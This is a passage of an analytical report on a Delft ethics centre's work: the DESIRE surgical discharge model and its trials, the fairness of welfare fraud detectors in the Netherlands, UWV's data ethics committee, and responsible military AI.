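DESIRE, a model that helps doctors decide whether a surgical patient still needs hospital care, can illustrate the method. The value is WHO's principle of human autonomy, and a suitable norm is that the doctor decides and the software only advises. According to MedPath's *Evaluation of Clinical Effectiveness and Implementation*, the hospital's registered trial of DESIRE has two requirements that fit this norm: the software cannot start any action, and the treating doctor assesses every patient independently. The registration doesn't mention WHO, so the link to WHO's principle is an inference.

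An auditor can easily check that the software does not start anything by itself, but it is harder to check that the doctor's assessment is independent, because a busy doctor who sees a "yes" on the screen may look less carefully for reasons to say no. The hospital could require doctors to record their own judgement before the software displays its answer. It could then count how often they change their minds after seeing the answer, and check whether they are right to. This would take time on every ward round, so someone would have to decide whether the extra control is worth that time.

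The principle of equity raises a different difficulty, because the trial excludes patients who cannot give informed consent in Dutch or English. This protects people from joining research they do not understand, but the trial will provide little evidence of how well DESIRE works for recent migrants. Using an interpreter would remove most of this conflict, and would be a modest example of what van den Hoven means by innovating to meet two obligations at once.

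### The discharge model

DESIRE predates the lab, and Delft did not build it. *Predicting need for hospital-specific interventional care after surgery* (2021) describes the first version, based on 1,677 patients discharged from a surgical oncology department between June 2017 and February 2020. On the second day after an operation, the model predicts whether the patient will still need one of three treatments: an unplanned reoperation, a radiological intervention, or antibiotics through a drip. The idea is that a patient who needs none of these could recover in a nursing home and free a hospital bed.

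A year later, van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues (2022) tested the approach at three non-academic Dutch hospitals in *Optimizing discharge after major surgery using an artificial intelligence-based decision support tool*. They trained new models on local records instead of reusing the original. Their study shows that the approach works elsewhere, but not whether another hospital could use Rotterdam's model unchanged.

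| Measure | First study (2021) | Three other hospitals (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Share of patients needing care whom the model caught | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Share of patients not needing care whom the model cleared | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Share of cleared patients who needed care after all | 8.3% | 10.7% |

The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A value of 0.88 means that, given one patient who needed care and one who did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 88% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

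The last row of the table matters most for safety. About 30% of the patients in the 2022 study needed one of the three treatments. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would identify 233 of the 299 who needed treatment and miss 66. It would clear 621 patients, roughly one in nine of whom would still need hospital treatment. That is much better than sending patients away at random, but a hospital could not safely leave the decision to the model. A stricter threshold would miss fewer patients but free fewer beds, so choosing one is an ethical decision as well as a technical one and requires more than accuracy figures.

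Both studies used the records of past patients. DESIRE has also gone through a three-month silent trial with 132 adults, in which the model made predictions about patients who were in hospital at the time, but their doctors did not see the results. This is a more realistic test of accuracy than using old records, but the trial was small. If 30% of the patients needed care, as in the 2022 study, there would be only about 40 cases for the model to identify. A silent trial also cannot show whether patients leave hospital sooner, because nobody acts on the predictions.

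In March 2025 van Genderen told ICT&health that if the hospital met "all preconditions", patients could go home four days earlier on average and readmissions would halve. A good model could help doctors discharge healthy patients sooner and keep some who would otherwise have left too early and returned. But van Genderen cited no study, and the evidence so far covers only how well DESIRE predicts. None of it comes from patients whose doctors used the predictions.

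The hospital's registered trial will be the first in which doctors see DESIRE's predictions. It plans to enrol 103 patients, with no control group. The main outcome is the share of patients who, within 30 days of their operation, die, return as an emergency or need more intensive care after an early transfer. The registration describes a transfer to a "rehabilitation area", not straight home. The trial can reveal whether early transfer leads to an alarming number of complications, which is sensible to find out first. It cannot show that readmissions have halved, because it has no comparison group, and length of stay is not among its registered outcomes.

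Tundra Space's *Clinical Evaluation of AI Decision Support for Early Rehabilitation After Surgery* gives 1 June 2026 as the planned start date and 1 July 2027 as the planned completion date. The hospital will use a cautious threshold and a fixed version of the model, which does not learn during the trial.

Erasmus MC sponsors the trial, and one of its surgeons leads it. Six of the 2022 study's ten authors worked at Erasmus MC, two at SAS, two at Treant (a care group in the north-east of the Netherlands) and none at Delft. Both studies of past patients appeared before TU Delft announced REAiHL in June 2023. Credit for the model and its accuracy belongs to the hospital and SAS, though the lab may well help the hospital introduce DESIRE responsibly.

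### Work for WHO since the designation

On 29 January 2026 the centre held an online workshop on AI and mental health, with WHO's support and as an official event ahead of the India AI Impact Summit. More than 30 experts took part. Their main concern was that people, especially the young, turn to generative AI for emotional support although nobody designed or tested it for that purpose. WHO reports three recommendations:

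- Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of general-purpose tools.
- Those who assess and monitor AI should include its effects on mental health, among them long-term effects such as emotional dependence.
- Developers of tools for mental health support should design them together with experts and with people who have experienced mental illness, including young people.

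The first recommendation is useful because it covers general chatbots, which a policy limited to medical products would miss. The second comes closest to something a regulator could check, if researchers can agree on how to measure emotional dependence. Caroline Figueroa of TU Delft pointed to another gap, the lack of consensus on how systems should refer a user in crisis to human help. All three recommendations come from a workshop and are not WHO guidelines, which require a separate review.

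Delft then hosted a meeting on 17–19 March 2026 for institutions that may join a new Consortium of Collaborating Centres on AI for Health. WHO wants the consortium to cover all six of its regions and to help member states adopt AI responsibly. The candidates agreed on priorities and initial ways of working together. WHO was still setting up the consortium at that point, and it isn't clear whether it has formally started since.

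It is also unclear whether the centre has shaped any WHO guidance since its designation. WHO and two other UN agencies launched joint guidelines on AI for health at the AI for Good summit in Geneva (Health Policy Watch, *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*), but Delft's contribution, if any, has not been established. The documented results of the centre's first year are a workshop and a preparatory meeting. These are a reasonable start for a body without WHO funding, but they hardly change how hospitals use AI.

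The need for such work is large. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, Kluge (2026), WHO's regional director for Europe, reported on a survey of the region's 53 member states. Only 8% (about four countries) had a strategy for AI in health, while nearly two-thirds already used AI in diagnosis, so more than half were using it in diagnosis without a strategy. Half had introduced chatbots for patients, and almost 40% had no ethical guidance on AI in health.

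A country without a strategy may still have rules. About half of the region's states belong to the EU, which already regulates medical devices and will later apply the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to those devices. The lack of training is a clearer gap, since only one country in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four trains those already at work.

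The centre is better placed to help with training than with strategy. WHO allows its collaborating centres to teach and build expertise within countries. A national strategy also requires advice on policy and law, which WHO keeps for itself, and a government willing to act on it.

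## Work for the Dutch government and on military AI

The centre hoped to help prevent a repeat of the *toeslagenaffaire*, a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to the money. For years, the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the bill. Families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they usually also refused them a payment plan.

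The authority wronged tens of thousands of parents in this way. Many fell into lasting debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 each.

From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

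But the model only selected whose papers an official would check. A family could lose its entire childcare benefit over a small mistake because the authority read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Investigators suspected some of the first known victims because they distrusted the families' childcare agency, not because of a score. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly without preventing most of it.

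Dutch courts have not ruled out risk scoring. In 2020 a court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of that case and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. Similar problems have continued to surface, including in fraud checks by the student finance agency DUO, which the computer scientist Hilde Weerts cites in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*.

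### What fairness requires of a fraud detector

The benefits agency UWV pays for research at Delft on how to avoid such failures. Eveline Jacobson and Bauke Wielinga work on the project, according to TU Delft's *Applied Projects*. Wielinga wrote its first paper, *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, which was presented at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness in 2023 and later expanded for the journal *AI and Ethics*.

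Wielinga starts from the common complaint that statistical measures of fairness compare percentages between groups and ignore what is at stake for the people in them. He draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each social good has its own proper criterion of distribution. Medical care, for example, should go to those who need it, so it is unjust if rich people get better care because they are rich. Wielinga uses this idea to ask what goods an algorithm distributes, by what criterion people should get them, who hands them out and to whom, and, if the algorithm is already in use, what criterion it applies in practice.

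His own example is an algorithm that selects recipients of unemployment benefit for fraud inspections and may flag people without a university education too often. The good being distributed is social security, and he assumes that it should be distributed according to need. Wrongly withholding what a person needs is a very serious harm, so the designers should minimise wrongful flags in every group. This demand takes priority when they cannot satisfy every demand of fairness. He suggests that the closest statistical measure is an equal rate of wrongful flags across groups.

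An invented example shows why designers need a priority. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B commit fraud. The detector catches 80% of the fraud in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each. In group A, it catches 80 fraudsters and wrongly flags 80 of the 900 innocent people, or 8.9%. In group B, it catches 160 and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 innocent people, or 20%. An innocent person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to come under suspicion, even though the detection rate and the share of correct flags are the same for both groups.

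The reason is that the share of innocent people flagged equals the number of fraudsters per innocent person, multiplied by the share of fraudsters caught and by the number of wrong flags per correct flag. If only the first of these three numbers differs between two groups, the share of innocent people flagged must also differ, unless the detector never flags an innocent person. The same constraint applied to the bank in the earlier example, which equalised the risk to innocent customers and found that its flags were less reliable in one group.

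UWV could change the threshold for one of the groups. The second and third rows below give invented but plausible figures for the results.

| Setting | Fraud caught (A / B) | Innocent people flagged (A / B) | Flags that are correct (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 80% | 8.9% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Stricter threshold for B | 80% / 55% | 8.9% / 8.9% | 50% / 61% |
| Looser threshold for A | 92% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 34% / 50% |

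Both changes equalise the risk to innocent people, so a rule that requires only equality gives no reason to prefer either. The stricter threshold reduces the number of innocent people flagged from 240 to 151, while the looser one raises it to 340. If a wrongful flag threatens something people need, Wielinga's argument implies that the agency should choose the stricter threshold and accept that it will miss more fraud in group B.

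That is useful because a claimant or a member of parliament can dispute the reason it gives for the choice. It does not establish how much missed fraud is too much. Separate thresholds may also be unlawful if the groups differ in ethnicity or sex, since the agency would then treat people differently because of those characteristics.

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), Buijsman applies John Rawls's theory of justice to the same choice. He proposes that designers identify the most vulnerable group and prioritise the fairness measure that affects it most. For people on benefits, the two approaches will often lead to the same measure. They could lead to different ones if the most vulnerable group suffered more from something other than wrongful flags, such as a system that overlooked people entitled to help.

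Wielinga admits that his theory fits some kinds of discrimination badly, because race and gender, unlike money and education, are not social goods in Walzer's sense. The theory still forbids racial discrimination, since race is not part of need, but gives it no special status. This is awkward for a project that developed in the aftermath of the benefits scandal, where nationality was one of the main issues.

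A flag leads to an inspection rather than directly to a lost benefit, and the inspection may be a nuisance or a catastrophe depending on what officials do next. Wielinga's first question, what the algorithm distributes in its institutional setting, covers this. The most useful design requirement may therefore lie outside the software, such as requiring UWV to keep paying until an official has established a violation.

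Amsterdam's experience suggests that even a carefully chosen measure may fail when used on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's attempt. The developers found that an early version of the model wrongly flagged migrants too often, and they corrected for this. In a live pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it.

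### UWV's risk scan and its ethics committee

UWV gave van den Hoven a more direct role in April 2022, when he became chair of its new Data Ethics Committee, according to TU Delft's *News & Events*. The committee may advise on any data application that affects clients, whether or not UWV asks it to. The IT magazine Computable named one other external member, Sandjai Bhulai, a professor of business analytics in Amsterdam. UWV also agreed to create a doctoral post in Delft on data ethics in social security.

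In 2019, UWV began developing a "risk scan" to find people who stayed abroad while claiming unemployment benefit, which the rules restrict. It finished introducing the scan nationally in May 2022. The scan used IP addresses, which can indicate where someone is logging in from. UWV had collected them through cookies on its websites without visitors' consent. It stopped the scan in February 2023, after outside lawyers advised that it broke privacy and telecommunications law. They also considered the structural use of IP data disproportionate.

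The social affairs minister, Karien van Gennip, explained in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023) that UWV's data protection officer had reported since 2020 that the cookies were unlawful, but that the scan's developers did not know their IP addresses came from those cookies. An external party had tested and validated the scan, and UWV's own legal check had been positive. A design requirement that developers record the origin and legal basis of every input would probably have exposed the problem before the national rollout.

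The scan had some sensible safeguards. A random sample made up 30% of the cases it sent to staff, who did not know which cases were random. They judged the cases the scan had flagged worth investigating four to five times as often as the random ones. UWV carried out 3,600 further investigations based on the scan. Of these, 13% ended in a fine or a demand for repayment, and the remaining 3,100 or so led to no sanction.

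A random sample also helps assess fairness. If an agency checks only people its model flags, it can't know how common fraud is among everyone else, and groups that it checks more will appear more dishonest. But comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group. The minister said that the scans did not use characteristics such as sex or origin. That protects privacy, but it means UWV can't measure unequal treatment with the scan's own data. When members of parliament asked her to rule out indirect discrimination, she replied that UWV was still examining the scan's features.

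Legal advice ended the scan, not the ethics committee. UWV staff did not begin a human rights assessment until November 2022, six months after the national rollout, and they abandoned it when the scan ended. The minister told parliament that the assessment had never reached the committee and that the committee had given no finished advice. However, a later UWV board paper, *Stand van zaken en governance Commissie Data Ethiek* (2024), lists the scan among seven applications whose ethical assessments involved the committee. Both accounts may be true if the paper counts work by the team of UWV staff that supports the committee.

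The committee had asked the consultancy KPMG to evaluate its first year, and the board paper also summarises that evaluation. Participants agreed that a proper ethical process mattered, and most valued the discussions. But they found the purpose, scope and timetable unclear, and they didn't know whether the committee's advice was binding.

To remedy this, the paper proposed that if the owner of an application disagrees with the committee, they would discuss it with the responsible board member. If they still disagreed, the whole board would decide. UWV would also report what it did with each piece of advice. The committee would still have no veto, but managers could no longer quietly ignore its advice. The paper includes a request for the board to approve this arrangement, but does not record the board's decision.

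It is hard to say how much of this comes from Delft. The committee's two main tools are a data ethics compass, which UWV published before it set up the committee, and a national human rights assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed. The new procedure for disagreements followed KPMG's evaluation, and the board paper does not mention Wielinga's argument about wrongful flags. Van den Hoven's chairmanship gave him access to UWV's decisions about algorithms, but these documents do not link him to any specific change to an algorithm.

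### Officials who take advice from AI, and experiments on the public

In a related project, Antonia Sattlegger, a doctoral researcher in Delft, studies who is responsible when an AI system advises a civil servant. One of her questions is what follows if the civil servant does not meet the conditions for being responsible. She collaborates on the project with ICTU, an organisation that carries out IT projects for the Dutch government.

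UWV's scan illustrates the problem. UWV staff made every decision themselves but did not know which characteristics had led the scan to select a person. UWV had a good reason for hiding this information, which was to prevent bias, but it meant that staff could not explain to claimants why the agency had picked them. On the Delft account of meaningful human control, somebody in the system has to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects. If the caseworker does not fill that role, UWV has to be able to name someone who does.

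In his four-year doctoral project with the province of Zuid-Holland, Joost Mollen studies experiments with digital technology in places such as "living labs", where developers test products in everyday surroundings. Medical researchers normally need each participant's consent, but a town testing sensors on lamp posts can hardly ask everyone who walks past, and residents may have no other route home. Mollen asks which values and norms should apply to such tests and how authorities should govern them. UWV's board paper likewise lists standards for digital experiments among the things still to develop.

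### Military AI

The Dutch Ministry of Defence uses AI in weapons and in non-lethal technology. By 2024 the centre had announced a doctoral project with the ministry on how people can keep meaningful control over these systems and what other values responsible use requires. Van den Hoven had earlier done theoretical work on meaningful human control, and the EGE endorsed it in 2018.

Van den Hoven has been more prominent in international discussions. In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at a summit in The Hague. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chairs it, and van den Hoven is one of the 17 other commissioners. The commission began meeting in 2024 and published its final report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. He was one of five commissioners on the drafting committee.

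The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers build in ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The armed forces that use the system must organise themselves accordingly. The idea is very close to design for values, and the chapter of recommendations opens by citing two of van den Hoven's publications. But the report's definition of the idea cites other sources, including a lawyers' initiative called "Lawful by Design". Van den Hoven was one of several people who brought similar ideas to the commission.

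The report says less about meaningful human control, his best-known concept. It mainly uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase from UN talks on autonomous weapons, which it describes as a successor to the older term. A footnote cites his 2018 paper with Santoni de Sio. Governments can accept the newer phrase more easily because it lets the amount of human involvement vary with the task, but this also makes it harder to check whether they are following it.

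The commission's second guiding principle holds that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This is in tension with its warning elsewhere against leaving risks to end users, who may be unable to correct flaws in a system. An operator with seconds to respond to a recommendation can be blamed for a designer's mistake. The commission's answer is that training and testing must give people enough knowledge to make an informed decision. That works only if commanders withdraw systems that their operators don't understand.

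Governments responded at the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. In their declaration, *Pathways to Action*, they take note of the report and urge a "responsible by design" approach. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS, the declaration includes two of the five core recommendations. The recommendations compare with the REAIM text as follows.

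| Core recommendation | In the 2026 declaration |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Included |
| Agree, in binding form, that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing | Included, as voluntary steps |
| Set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society | Absent, though the text expects further summits |
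| Create a central network of experts | Absent, though the text supports regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs |

On nuclear weapons, the commission recommended a commitment "at a legally binding level" but weakened this by accepting national policy declarations, which are not normally binding, as one way to make it. The commission said that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made some commitment to human control. RSIS notes, however, that every nuclear-armed state either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained.

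Support for the summits has also fallen. The 2023 declaration had 58 endorsements and the 2024 one had 63. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed in A Coruña, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom but not China or the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrain themselves less.

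The declaration is not binding, so a country that signed it can still field a badly tested system without breaking any legally enforceable promise. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons could produce binding rules, but after a November 2026 conference it was unclear whether negotiations on such rules would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

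### Influence at home and the question of who pays

Van den Hoven's clearest influence on Dutch policy was through research funding and predates the centre. He founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. The programme funded projects in which ethicists and social scientists worked with engineers while a technology was still being developed, and outside parties advised on how to use the results. This made the idea behind design for values part of the conditions for public funding. The programme influenced what researchers studied, but this does not show that ministries then built better systems.

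The Dutch state has since become a regular client. UWV finances research on its own field and chose van den Hoven to chair its ethics committee. The defence ministry collaborates on research about its own weapons. The foreign ministry initiated the Global Commission, two Dutch ministers wrote the foreword to its report, and both their ministries commented during the drafting. These ties show that officials want the advice. However, an organisation that pays for ethical research on itself can choose convenient questions, and researchers who hope for another contract may soften their answers. The same objection applies to SAS's role in the hospital laboratory.

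The usual reply is that ethicists need access to real systems, which only the organisations can give, and that they publish their results. This reply has some force here. Wielinga discloses UWV's funding in his paper, and his conclusion may be uncomfortable for an agency under pressure to catch fraud. The Global Commission's report says that its views are those of the chair and commissioners alone.

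Yet Wielinga's published argument uses a hypothetical algorithm and no UWV data, so it did not depend on the access that is supposed to justify the arrangement. The committee does have access to real systems, but under the 2024 proposal it would report to UWV's board twice a year, and the proposal does not mention reporting to the public. The minister refused to publish the risk scan's indicators because fraudsters could exploit them, and offered members of parliament a confidential briefing instead.

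That is a fair reason to keep some indicators secret, but it doesn't apply to the committee's ethical advice. UWV could publish each opinion, with the sensitive details removed, and the board's response. Outsiders could then see whether van den Hoven's committee had ever given the agency unwelcome advice, and whether the agency had followed it.
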